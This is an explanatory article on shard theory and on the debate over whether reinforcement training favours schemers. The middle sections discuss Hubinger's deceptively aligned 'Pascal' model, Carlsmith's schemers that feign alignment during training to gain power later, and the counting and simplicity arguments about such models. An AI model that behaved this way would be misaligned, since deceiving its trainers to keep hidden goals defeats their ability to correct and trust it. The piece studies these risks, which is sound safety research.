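# Shard theory: learned values as many context-dependent influences instead of one goal

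## Reinforcement learning, learned goals and description length

Shard theory is a hypothesis about the values that a learning system acquires when reward shapes its behaviour. It holds that a neural network trained this way has many influences on its decisions, each tied to the kind of situation in which it formed, rather than one goal that someone could replace without changing the network's skills. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) argued for this view in *Shard Theory*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum. The hypothesis bears on an influential argument in AI safety that training favours systems with simple, arbitrary goals because such goals take little information to specify. That argument usually assumes that the goal is a separate part of the system.

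### Training by reward

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the pixels of an image or encoded text, and transforms them into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. Instead of setting the parameters by hand, engineers choose a measure of how well the network does and run gradient descent. In gradient descent, a program works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would improve the measure, shifts all the parameters a little in those directions, and repeats this many times. The gradient is the list of those directions.

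In reinforcement learning, performance is measured by reward, a number that the training set-up assigns based on what the system does. The network receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and returns a probability for each available action. This mapping from states to action probabilities is the policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the network's parameters are $\theta$. Training produces the policy by adjusting $\theta$, and it is easy to confuse the policy with the algorithm that makes these adjustments when discussing what "the AI" is trying to achieve.

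Rewards often come many steps after the actions that led to them, such as a turn in a maze, so reinforcement learning algorithms work with the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward, usually with later rewards discounted. Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.99. A final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 when the agent needs fifteen steps to reach it and 0.84 when it needs seventeen, so discounting slightly favours the shorter route.

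The basic policy-gradient update, the core of an early method called REINFORCE, then has this form:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \cdot R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, a small positive number, and $R$ is the reward or return that followed the action. Moving the parameters in the direction given by the last factor makes the action just taken more probable in that state. Over many episodes, the log-probability of actions that lead to high returns goes up and that of actions that lead to low returns goes down (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) replaces $R$ with $R - b$, where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward. With a baseline of 5, an action that earned a reward of 3 becomes less likely, even though the reward was positive. The baseline makes the updates less noisy without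 changing their expected value.

For example, suppose a policy at a fork in a maze has one parameter, $\theta$, and turns left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, that probability is 0.5, and the gradient of the log-probability of turning left is also 0.5. If the agent turns left and receives a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 raises $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability of turning left to about 0.62. A reward of −1 would instead lower the probability to about 0.38.

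Reward acts only as a multiplier in this rule, and the network need not receive it as an input. The update changes the probability of an action in a state and, because the same parameters are used for every state, the probabilities of actions in other states that the network processes similarly. Nothing in the update writes a description of the rewarded outcome into the parameters. In Lambert's derivation, the terms for how the environment responds to an action also vanish from the gradient, because they don't depend on the parameters.

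The same rule applies to large language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train the model to predict text and follow instructions. They then reward it using either a score from a second model that has learned human preferences or an automatic check, such as checking a mathematical answer. Simpler algorithms give one score to a whole response, so each token in a successful answer gets the same credit, even if it contributed nothing. Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a network that already has much knowledge and skill, unlike a maze agent that starts with random parameters.

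### World models, planning and utility

An agent can turn left at a fork because left turns there have been rewarded, without any idea of where the corridor leads. Another agent might have a world model, the part of a learner's knowledge that predicts what is true and what actions lead to. In the formal theory, a world model is a set of probabilities, one for each next state given the current state and an action. If these probabilities are known and the states are few enough to list, the best policy can be calculated without trial and error. In most realistic settings they are unknown, which is why engineers use reinforcement learning.

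A learner with a world model can plan by predicting the outcomes of several courses of action and choosing the one with the best predicted outcome. Strong chess and Go programs work this way. Programmers write the search procedure, and the program learns to judge which positions are promising.

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome and so ranks all outcomes in one fixed order, whatever situation the agent is in. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results. An even chance of something worth 10 or nothing therefore has an expected utility of 5, which is better than a certain 4. *Reinforcement Learning* treats choosing the policy with the highest expected total reward as an instance of this principle. Engineers judge a policy by this standard, but the policy itself may have no standard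 for comparing outcomes, or may have a different one.

Shard theory instead describes contextual values, which are influences on decisions whose strength depends on the situation, including the learner's internal state. For example, food influences a person's choices far more when they are hungry than when they are full.

Engineers build some systems with an exchangeable goal. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, takes the goal $g$ as an extra input. If $g$ is a location, changing it makes the same network, with the same navigation skills, head somewhere else. The term "goal slot" refers to a supposed component of this kind inside an ordinary network, a separate place that holds the system's goal and could be refilled without changing its skills. Ordinary policy networks aren't designed with a goal slot, so if one has a slot, training must have produced it.

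### The goal a trained model optimises for

The standard vocabulary for goals that arise in training comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimiser, because its human designer did the searching. Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches through possible parameter values, and the paper calls it the base optimiser when it trains a network. The trained network might also run a search of its own, which would make it a mesa-optimiser (*mesa* is the paper's counterpart to *meta*, for "below"). The objective it uses in that search is its mesa-objective.

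Programmers write down the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return. They do not write down the mesa-objective. Training finds some objective that performs well in the training environment, and more than one may do so. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" then earn exactly the same reward. Move the agent to mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, and it might go to the door, or it might go, just as competently, to the red objects. (It might also simply stop working.)

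"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes the mesa-objective, which is the goal a network's internal search procedure uses, from the behavioural objective, which is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Anything, even a brick, has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, so behaviour that looks purposeful does not by itself establish that a network has a mesa-objective.

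### Inductive bias and description length

Both goals in the red-door maze earn full reward, so reward alone cannot determine which one training produces. That depends on inductive bias, which is anything that makes training pick one of several solutions that fit the training data equally well. In the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger gave the example of an image classifier trained on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another, then tested with the colours swapped. The classifier could go by colour or by shape, and in practice it goes by colour. Inductive bias can come from deliberate choices, such as a penalty on large parameters, or from the architecture. Neural networks tend to fit simple functions to data even without such a penalty.

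In this debate, simplicity is usually measured by description length, the number of bits needed to specify an algorithm in a chosen language. A thousand alternating zeros and ones have a short description ("write 01 five hundred times"), while a thousand coin tosses generally have none much shorter than the full list of results. Hubinger and colleagues compare two ways to solve one long, complicated maze. A list of every turn takes many bits, but a general procedure for finding a path through any maze takes fairly few, so strong pressure towards short descriptions could produce the general procedure even if training contained only that one maze.

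How simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) contrasts a natural language, in which a string of only zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" language in which the second string is simpler. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another if a translator is put in front of it, so the lengths of the shortest descriptions of any given thing in the two languages differ by at most the length of a translator. But that length may be large compared with the difference under dispute.

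Defenders of the approach reply that the choice of language stops mattering as data accumulate. Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats the choice as an issue only for short sequences. This reply works for predicting a sequence that keeps growing, but it helps much less with the red-door agent. "Door" and "red thing" predict the same behaviour in every training maze, so more mazes of the same kind will never distinguish them, and the language may decide which counts as simpler. For a neural network, the relevant language is whatever encoding its architecture and parameters provide. A goal that takes two words of English may not have a short description in that encoding.

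A simplicity prior turns lengths into probabilities. Ray Solomonoff proposed the classic version in the 1960s. It gives each program $p$, with a length of $\ell(p)$ bits, the weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$, which is the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for every bit. The prior probability of seeing a string that begins with $x$ is then, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states it, the sum over all programs whose output begins that way:

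$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

$U$ stands for the machine that runs the programs, so the formula includes the choice of programming language. No computer can calculate $M$ exactly, though programs can approximate it ever more closely.

Suppose two programs fit the training data perfectly, one 500 bits long and the other 510. Their weights are $2^{-500}$ and $2^{-510}$, so the odds are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, to 1 for the shorter program. Lengths of 5,000,000 and 5,000,010 bits would give the same odds, because the odds depend only on the difference in length. A difference of 20 bits would make them about a million to one. However, 1,024 different 510-bit programs, all pursuing the same sort of goal, would together weigh as much as the single 500-bit program.

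Hubinger used this scale in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* to describe how hard it might be to avoid a deceptive model. A modest correction to training might suffice if the honest alternative is 10 bits behind, but developers may have to rebuild the training process from scratch if it is 10,000 bits behind. He did not claim to know how large the gap is. All such odds also assume that training selects networks roughly as this prior would, and Hubinger described the inductive biases of machine learning as poorly understood.

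### Scheming, and three positions on learned goals

The deceptive model in that comparison is what Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a schemer. A schemer performs well in training so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later, and it wants that power in order to pursue some other goal. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from AIs that pretend to be better aligned with their developers' wishes than they are but have no such plan, and from AIs that understand how their training works and aim at high reward for its own sake. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed AI that is trained with baseline methods and understands its own situation.

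Hubinger is the main proponent of the simplicity argument. Its central step divides a model into a world model, a planning procedure and an objective, and compares models only by their objectives. A schemer behaves well in training whatever its ultimate goal is, so its objective can be the long-term goal with the shortest description. Carlsmith thinks schemers' goals probably are simpler in some sense, but he gives this little independent weight and suspects that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

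Pope and Turner dispute the idea that a goal is separate from the rest of a system. They define a shard as a set of computations that becomes active in particular contexts, influences decisions, and has been strengthened by similar past reinforcement events. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding and becomes more inclined to seek that friend out. If values form this way, the same parameters may encode both what a system pursues and how it pursues it, which is called entanglement. It is then unclear what the description length of the goal alone would be.

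Others accept that values may start out context-dependent but deny that they stay that way in a capable agent. They cite arguments from decision theory that an agent works against itself unless it is coherent, meaning that it chooses across all situations as if maximising one consistent utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of such arguments. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues assumed that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, but noted that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one. On the coherence view, shard theory could be right about how values begin, but a sufficiently capable system could still end up with a single goal.

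## The argument that training favours simple, interchangeable goals

Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* starts from the generous assumption that developers have found every kind of situation in which a half-right model would fail, and have trained on all of them. The agent that headed for red objects would have met blue doors and lost the habit. A model can then score well only if it fully understands what its developers want. But it can understand their goal without sharing it. A model that shares the goal and a schemer that knows the goal and pretends to share it will behave identically throughout training. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish them, so inductive bias determines which one training produces.

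Hubinger considers two accounts of that bias. Under low path dependence, similar training runs all end at much the same solution, roughly the simplest one that fits the data. Under high path dependence, the result depends on the order in which a network picks up its abilities. The simplicity argument assumes low path dependence, which he thought a little more likely. He cites "grokking", in which a network learning arithmetic performs poorly for a long time and then learns exactly the right algorithm. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared gradient descent with setting a network's parameters at random and keeping only the settings that fit the data. The two methods reach a given solution with fairly similar probabilities, which suggests that the route gradient descent takes matters little.

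### Three models that pass every test

Hubinger sorts the models that would pass using an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher. In the analogy, God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever it says, so he studies it closely. Blaise Pascal would rather be doing mathematics, but he follows the Bible exactly because he doesn't want to go to hell.

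The model that corresponds to Jesus, which Hubinger calls internally aligned, has the training goal itself written into its parameters. The Luther model is corrigibly aligned. Its parameters hold a pointer, an instruction to find out what some source wants and then do it. The Pascal model is deceptively aligned, which is Hubinger's term for a schemer. It behaves well because training would otherwise change its goal before it could pursue that goal.

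Hubinger then treats each model as having three parts: a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds ways to reach a goal, and the mesa-objective that this procedure works towards. If the parts are separate, the description length of the whole is a sum:

$$\ell(\text{model}) = \ell(W) + \ell(P) + \ell(O)$$

$W$ is the world model, $P$ is the optimisation procedure and $O$ is the objective. The length of $O$ is measured given that $W$ and $P$ already exist. "Gold coins" can be a short objective because a good world model already contains the concept of a gold coin.

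All three models have to understand the world to do well on hard and varied tasks, so Hubinger treats their world models as essentially the same. They also have to work out how to carry out those tasks, so he treats their optimisation procedures as essentially the same too. The terms $\ell(W)$ and $\ell(P)$ therefore cancel in any comparison between the models, leaving only $\ell(O)$.

The internally aligned model must encode the whole training goal, which takes many bits if developers want something complicated. The corrigibly aligned model needs fewer bits because it only points to a source for the goal, but it must point to exactly the right one. "What this person says" and "what the head of the company says" may agree nearly all the time, and a model that relies on the wrong one will lose reward when they differ. Hubinger compares the corrigibly aligned model to a duckling that takes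 the first thing it sees for its mother. That rule is short and usually works, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first. A more reliable rule would be longer.

The schemer avoids both problems, because any long-term goal gives it the same reason to do what training rewards. Its objective can be whichever long-term goal has the shortest description, perhaps one about gold coins, stamps or paperclips. The goals are interchangeable in that swapping one for another doesn't change behaviour in training.

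As an invented example, suppose the full training goal takes 500 bits to describe, the shortest adequate pointer takes 80, and "as many gold coins as possible, for ever" takes 30. A simplicity prior then favours the schemer over the corrigibly aligned model by $2^{50}$ to 1 (about a thousand trillion to one), and over the internally aligned model by far more. If developers make the training goal more complicated, the 500 and the 80 go up but the 30 stays the same. Hubinger concludes that the schemer must have the shortest description if the training goal is complex enough.

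Hubinger argues that a schemer doesn't need more parameters than the other two models, even though it has to represent the training goal as well as its own. It can infer what the developers want each time it runs, using a world model that all three models have. The result is held only in the network's temporary values (its activations), so it takes up no room in the parameters. This requires more computation but doesn't make the schemer's description longer.

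### Where the argument needs a goal slot

The argument needs the model to have a goal slot so that $\ell(W)$ and $\ell(P)$ cancel. The term comes from a passage by Carlsmith, who observes that some analyses of schemers treat a model as a "goal-achieving engine" that is cleanly separable from its "goal slot", so that a new goal would redirect the same engine at once. Belrose and Pope (2024) quote the passage in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* to criticise the idea.

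Goals in such a system are easy to compare by length. The engine takes the same number of bits whatever the slot contains, so the shortest goal gives the shortest model. The simplicity argument assumes that ordinary training produces something close to this kind of system.

The argument can work even if the goal is not a separate physical component, as long as the rest of the model takes about the same number of bits to specify whichever goal it serves. In the invented example, the schemer's objective is 50 bits shorter than the corrigibly aligned model's. If an optimisation procedure that reaches gold coins by way of good behaviour takes 60 bits more than one that simply does what the developers ask, the schemer is 10 bits longer overall. Sixty bits is tiny compared with the size of a modern network, so two procedures could be "essentially the same" and still differ by enough to cancel the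 schemer's advantage. The argument needs the difference between the procedures to be smaller than the difference between the objectives.

Hubinger offered the three-part division as a concrete picture to reason with, without insisting that models really have three parts. He expected the conclusions to carry over to messier systems. The division fits the mesa-optimisers that he and colleagues wrote about in 2019. Its implications are less clear for a network whose goals and skills share parameters, which is the kind Pope and Turner expect.

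### Speed, and the size of the gap

A schemer has to reason more than the alternative models. An internally aligned model can go straight to planning how to achieve the training goal. A schemer that wants gold coins must first work out that behaving well now will bring it more coins later. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats speed as the one respect in which the schemer is clearly worse. If training favours models that do less computation, as well as models with short descriptions, the extra reasoning counts against scheming.

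Hubinger didn't think a preference for speed would matter much. Developers build large models because the extra computation makes them better, so a strong preference for speed would produce models that nobody wants. He cited results from language models of different sizes on a translation task, in which the models only just large enough to fit the training data performed worst on new text. He argued that a pure preference for speed would select these models because they fit the data with the least computation.

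This is good evidence against an extreme preference for speed, but weaker evidence against a mild one. The number of parameters only roughly tracks the amount of computation, and a few extra steps of reasoning are a much smaller change than resizing the whole network. A weak preference for speed could have almost no effect on performance on ordinary tasks and still determine which of two otherwise equally good models training favours.

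Hubinger left the size of the gap in bits open and presented its direction as only his best guess. He also said that training certainly has inductive biases besides simplicity and speed, and that he concentrated on these two because researchers understand them best. A model might also fall outside his three classes by pursuing something that almost always coincides with the training goal, without scheming and without a perfect pointer. When asked which class humans belong to, he said that they are a mixture, and that trained networks would probably be "a complex mess" too. He thought the same analysis could still be used to estimate how much of each class the mixture contains.

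### When the path of training matters

Under high path dependence, Hubinger asks how gradient descent could reach each kind of model from an ordinary starting point, rather than comparing the models' description lengths. He considers a route more likely if it is short and every step improves performance.

In all three routes, the network first learns proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the training goal. An agent trained to collect gold coins, for example, might act on a crude coin detector. The agent would become internally aligned only if gradient descent perfected the detector before the agent learned that it was in training. Hubinger thinks this order is very unlikely, because each improvement to a proxy improves performance less than the last, while knowledge of the world improves it a lot, especially early on. The agent will therefore probably understand what its developers want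 while its proxies are still faulty.

At that point the agent knows more about the training goal than its behaviour reflects, and there are two ways to close the gap. One is to replace the proxies with a pointer to the part of the world model that represents what the developers want. This leads to corrigible alignment, but the pointer needs many small corrections before it is right in every situation. The other is to keep the faulty proxies but extend them in time, so that an agent that sought coins in the current episode now seeks coins for ever. The agent can already plan, so it behaves well in training as a means to future coins, and everything it knows about its developers' wishes immediately improves its performance.

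Hubinger thinks the second change is much simpler, and stable once it has happened. A schemer performs equally well whether it pursues coins or stamps, so reward no longer pushes its goal in any direction. The proxies the network had at the time become its permanent goals. These goals are arbitrary because they are left over from early training, and unlike in the other version of the argument, they need not be especially simple.

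This version also assumes something like a goal slot, so that changing a goal's time span leaves the agent's planning skills intact and redirects all of them to the new goal. Because gradient descent moves in small steps, it also requires that a goal reaching slightly further into the future does slightly better in training, well before it reaches far enough to support a plan to deceive anyone.

The argument is weaker where the training goal is simple. Hubinger guessed, without much confidence, that training a language model only to predict text would not produce a schemer, because prediction may be an easy goal to learn exactly. He worried more about later training on human feedback, where the goal might be as complicated as winning people's approval.

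### Counting schemers and counting overfitters

Before comparing lengths, Hubinger gave a rougher version of the argument, which counts models. He said there is "essentially only one" way to have exactly God's values and there are several ways to point to the Bible, but a Pascal can care about anything at all, so Pascals are the largest group.

Carlsmith notes that people sometimes present this counting argument as an argument about simplicity, and complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague. He describes a strict and a hazy form of the argument. In the strict form, non-schemers need fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while schemers can have almost any long-term goal, so high-scoring schemers outnumber high-scoring non-schemers and training will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rely on this form, because training might favour non-schemers even if there are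 fewer of them. He gives more weight to the hazy form, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid them.

Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything useful. A network overfits when it does well on its training data but fails on new cases. There are "more" ways to overfit than to generalise, because only generalising requires the right answers to new cases. By the logic of the strict count, training should therefore nearly always produce a network that overfits.

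They work this out for a network that Caballero and colleagues (2022) trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ ways to assign an answer to every problem. That number has about 430 million digits. The training data contained only 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those leaves $19{,}999^{99{,}999{,}008}$ assignments, still a number with about 430 million digits. On average, one of these assignments is right for only about 1 in 20,000 of the remaining problems. If training picked among them with equal probability, the network would have essentially no chance of being able to add, but networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems.

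The counting argument also predicts that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more of the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better. Networks generalise well even though they can represent bad solutions. Goldstein and colleagues produced networks with bad solutions on purpose by rewarding failure on a separate set of examples. These networks got nearly everything right in training but did no better than chance on new data, and many had parameters close to those of a network that generalised well. Ordinary training therefore passes close to bad solutions and still ends at a good one.

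Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give all of them equal probability. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. Elsewhere it gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes are "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", every event has a probability of one half. They discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's proposal to apply the rule only to whatever explains everything else. A goal slot would explain a model's behaviour, so his proposal might allow counting goals but not behaviours. Belrose and Pope reject this argument because they deny that a model's goal is a separate cause of what it does. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, compared with Carlsmith's 25 per cent.

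Carlsmith replied that before anyone had seen how neural networks behave, it may have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously. The discovery that training avoids overfitting does not by itself show that training avoids scheming.

### Counting programs instead of behaviours

Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted programs instead of possible tables of answers. They counted each table once, which gives the rule of addition the same weight as a random table that would take about 179 megabytes to write down. Many different programs can produce the same table, and a short program has more variants than a long one because it leaves more room for bits that do nothing.

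In the addition example, suppose a memory holds 100,000 bits and a program for addition needs 1,000 of them. The other 99,000 can take any values, so $2^{99{,}000}$ ways of filling the memory produce correct addition. A program that stores the 992 training answers in a table needs about 14 bits for each answer, or over 14,000 bits in total. That leaves fewer than $2^{86{,}000}$ ways of filling the memory, including every possible way of answering the other problems. Programs that add correctly therefore outnumber programs that memorise by at least $2^{13{,}000}$ to 1. By this count, one should expect generalisation, so the parody fails.

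Belrose and Pope offer a second parody, aimed at simplicity itself. They point out that an overfitting network could give the same answer to every new problem, and that a constant is simpler than addition. But such a network must still get the training problems right, so it has to either store their answers, or add correctly and keep a record of which problems to add. Both take more bits than addition alone. This parody is therefore a much weaker objection to arguments from description length than the first.

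In the discussion of the essay, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described the counting and simplicity arguments as two sides of the same argument. The counting argument is that a list of goals that begins "aardvark, abacus" and runs through the dictionary is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness". The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and if a program stops after "is", whatever bits come next in memory will serve as its goal. Byrnes connects the two because any bits that a short specification leaves free can be filled in many ways.

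His example also shows why simplicity might not count against a schemer as it does against an overfitted program. A program that memorises needs bits to store every training answer, but a schemer needs no extra bits for an arbitrary goal, because its planning leads from any long-term goal to the right answers in training. This is true only if the planning works equally well for any goal, which again requires something like a goal slot. The model must also already understand its situation and be able to carry out a long deception. Byrnes accepts this last condition, and agrees that the count is negligible evidence of danger where scheming is not a realistic option for a model.

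The corrected count is hard to apply to real networks. One of the essay's two authors answered Hubinger that gradient descent adjusts the parameters of a network whose size and structure are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Hubinger responded that the calculation can be adapted to programs of a fixed size, and that he would be happy to count settings of the actual parameters, but that nobody understands them well enough to do it. His talk had said there is "essentially only one" internally aligned model. That cannot be right as a count of parameter settings, because swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, gives different parameters and exactly the same behaviour. He defended the remark as an informal summary of a more careful argument, but the number of settings that belong to each of his three classes is still unknown.

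### What counting adds

Zack Davis, a writer on the forum LessWrong, asked in the same discussion why the number of possible goals matters once they are weighted by simplicity, so that some are much more probable than others. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket will probably lose, but this inference depends on every ticket having the same chance. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, an observer can be confident that its probability of landing heads is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong.

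One respondent told Davis that the count still matters, because the number of goals of each kind must be multiplied by their probability. The respondent held that under any reasonable weighting, goals that differ from human values are far more likely overall. Davis replied that such a general argument would also rule out things that deep learning already does well, such as classifying images or following instructions in a language that the instruction training did not cover. He added that in the video game CoinRun, researchers corrected an agent's mistaken goal by changing only a couple of per cent of its training episodes.

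Davis seems to be right that the argument depends mostly on the weights. Hubinger's method supports him, since it compares only the shortest objective in each class and treats this as a good approximation to the whole class, so the number of other possible goals hardly matters. However, this does not show that training would produce the goal the developers wanted. Byrnes pointed out that if training always chose the simplest goal, that goal might be something like "blackness", which would be no closer to what anyone wanted. Also, in Davis's examples the wrong solution eventually gives wrong answers in training, while a competent schemer's goal never does.

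*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, returns to the choice of what to count, using a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a straight line is then drawn at random between two points on the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means. It is one third if one picks the two ends at random, one half if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if one picks the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. According to the post, drawing a goal at random from all possible goals has the same problem. Counting goals reduces a complicated network to a much simpler space, and the proportions in that space depend on how one makes the reduction, much as Greenland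 looks almost as large as Africa on some maps.

A critic of the post replied that the choice of space hardly matters, because goals compatible with human survival would be a tiny fraction of nearly any reasonably defined space. The post's author answered that only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not very hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author still allows that counting provides some evidence about the goals of AI systems, but that this evidence is weaker the further the count is from how developers train them.

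## How reinforcement builds shards

Pope and Turner start from the training process instead of counting possible goals. They trace what a single reward changes inside a learner and how many such changes add up. In *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), the AI safety researcher David Udell describes shard theory as a research programme that aims to explain how a learner's rewards relate to the values it ends up with, in both humans and artificial systems.

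Most of the early work was about humans. Pope gave his reason in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Developers want AI systems to respect human values but can't list everything those values include. He compared the task to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but a second painting also has brushstrokes and smells of paint, which the photographer might not think to record. Pope hopes that copying the process by which humans form values would also carry over features that nobody knew to ask for.

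### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner's September 2022 essay on human values makes three assumptions. The first is that the cortex, which they treat as responsible for most learned thought and decisions, starts out with largely random small-scale connections. Genes lay out its broad structure, much as engineers choose a neural network's architecture before setting its parameters to random numbers. On AXRP, Pope added that the genome does specify how the cortex starts out, but with little information about behaviour. He also acknowledged that genes specify some circuits outside the cortex exactly.

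The second assumption is that the brain learns by continually predicting what it will sense next, comparing the prediction with what happens, and adjusting. In Pope and Turner's account, this process builds the brain's world model. Language models learn from text in a similar way.

The third is that the brain does reinforcement learning. Simple circuits set by the genes produce a reward in response to signals such as sugar on the tongue, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to the reward. Deciding which ones to strengthen is called credit assignment. In the friendship example from CHAI, a friend's smile can strengthen the thought of telling a joke as well as the decision to meet.

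Pope and Turner infer from the first assumption that genes cannot install most human values directly. A person's concept of death forms through learning, at a location in the cortex that can't be predicted in advance. Engineers have a similar problem when they try to find the concept of a tree in a trained network. The genome therefore can't contain a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. It can only attach rewards to signals with predictable locations, such as those from the taste buds, and learning has to produce the rest.

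### From a reflex to a plan

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who comes to value apple juice. They present the mechanism as speculation, though they don't hedge every step of the story. They suppose that the baby's genes supply a circuit that produces a reward when she is hungry and tastes sugar.

At first, a baby has almost no world model. She happens to pick up a pouch of juice in front of her, takes a sip, and receives a reward, which makes the same actions more likely in similar situations. After enough repetitions, she reflexively reaches for a pouch when it appears in the middle of her view. Juice behind her doesn't affect what she does, because she cannot yet represent things she doesn't see.

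Meanwhile, learning to predict her surroundings gives her a rough model of the room, including things that are out of sight. Suppose a pouch is behind her in this model and she happens to turn round. She sees the pouch, her old reflex makes her grab it, and she drinks. The reward strengthens the turn as well as the grab, and it ties the turn to situations in which she believes juice is behind her. After many such episodes, her actions depend on where she believes the juice is, and no longer only on what she can see.

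The baby next develops a crude form of planning. She already predicts the results of many of her movements, so a rule such as "if this movement will probably bring a pouch into view, make it" requires little more. Reward strengthens the rule whenever it leads to juice. Because the rule refers to a predicted result rather than a fixed movement, it can help her reach juice in a room she has never been in.

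By now rewards have given her other inclinations too, such as one towards friendly adults. If an adult is on one side of her and juice on the other, turning back and forth gets her neither, so rewards tend to favour settling on one plan. Pope and Turner call the process that combines her inclinations into a plan "bidding". When the juice-shard is active, it affects her thinking in ways that have made plans leading to juice more likely before. For example, it might bring a memory of drinking juice to mind just as she is choosing.

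Some brains do something quite close to the metaphorical "bidding" of shards. The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet describes how brain regions in the lamprey, a jawless fish, each control one behaviour, such as fleeing or building a nest. Each region sends a signal to a structure called the striatum, and the signal is stronger when the behaviour suits the situation. The striatum lets the strongest bid through and blocks the rest. Pope and Turner are less definite about the mechanism, leaving open how a planner combines the bids and how much weight each shard has.

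### Shards, subshards and subagents

The baby's juice-seeking habits were all reinforced by similar rewards for drinking juice, so they form one shard. Pope and Turner call each of these habits a subshard. One subshard is "If juice is in front of me, grab it", and another is turning towards juice that she remembers. Udell uses the example of a lollipop to describe how subshards can form chains. In the juice example, turning round puts the juice in front of the baby, which activates the grabbing reflex.

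A shard's context is whatever inputs reach its computations in the brain. These include hunger, memories and passing thoughts as well as the person's surroundings, so merely thinking of a friend can make someone feel inclined to call them. Shards range from simple ones that are little more than reflexes to sophisticated ones that can use the planner to bring about a distant result.

Pope and Turner deny that shards are full subagents, meaning smaller agents inside the larger one, each with its own beliefs and plans. They guess that most shards optimise only in the way a thermostat or bacterium does. Turner told one reader that even the most advanced shards probably have no private world model to consult separately from other shards. He added that he knew relatively little about how advanced shards would behave.

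Another reader objected that the theory describes reflexes and shards that negotiate like rational agents, but has little on the stage in between. If each advanced shard becomes an agent, the theory still has to explain how that shard's goals arise. The juice example partly answers this objection by showing how a reflex can come to use a world model and then a planner, but it doesn't explain how the result becomes as capable as an adult who saves for a house.

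The definition is also loose. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who summarised the theory in December 2022, found no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a given network. The essay gives no rule for deciding which past rewards count as "similar", so rewards for juice and rewards for milk could have built one shard or two. The theory still rules some things out, because every shard must have a history of reinforcement. Pope and Turner give the invented claim that tall sunflowers make people timid. Few people have been rewarded for being timid near sunflowers, so shard theory gives no reason to expect this effect.

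### Influences on decisions, not grades for outcomes

Pope and Turner define a value as a contextual influence on decisions. On this definition, someone who values a friendship has something in their mind that makes decisions such as visiting the friend more likely when relevant thoughts or surroundings activate it. They contrast this with a utility function, which assigns fixed scores to outcomes.

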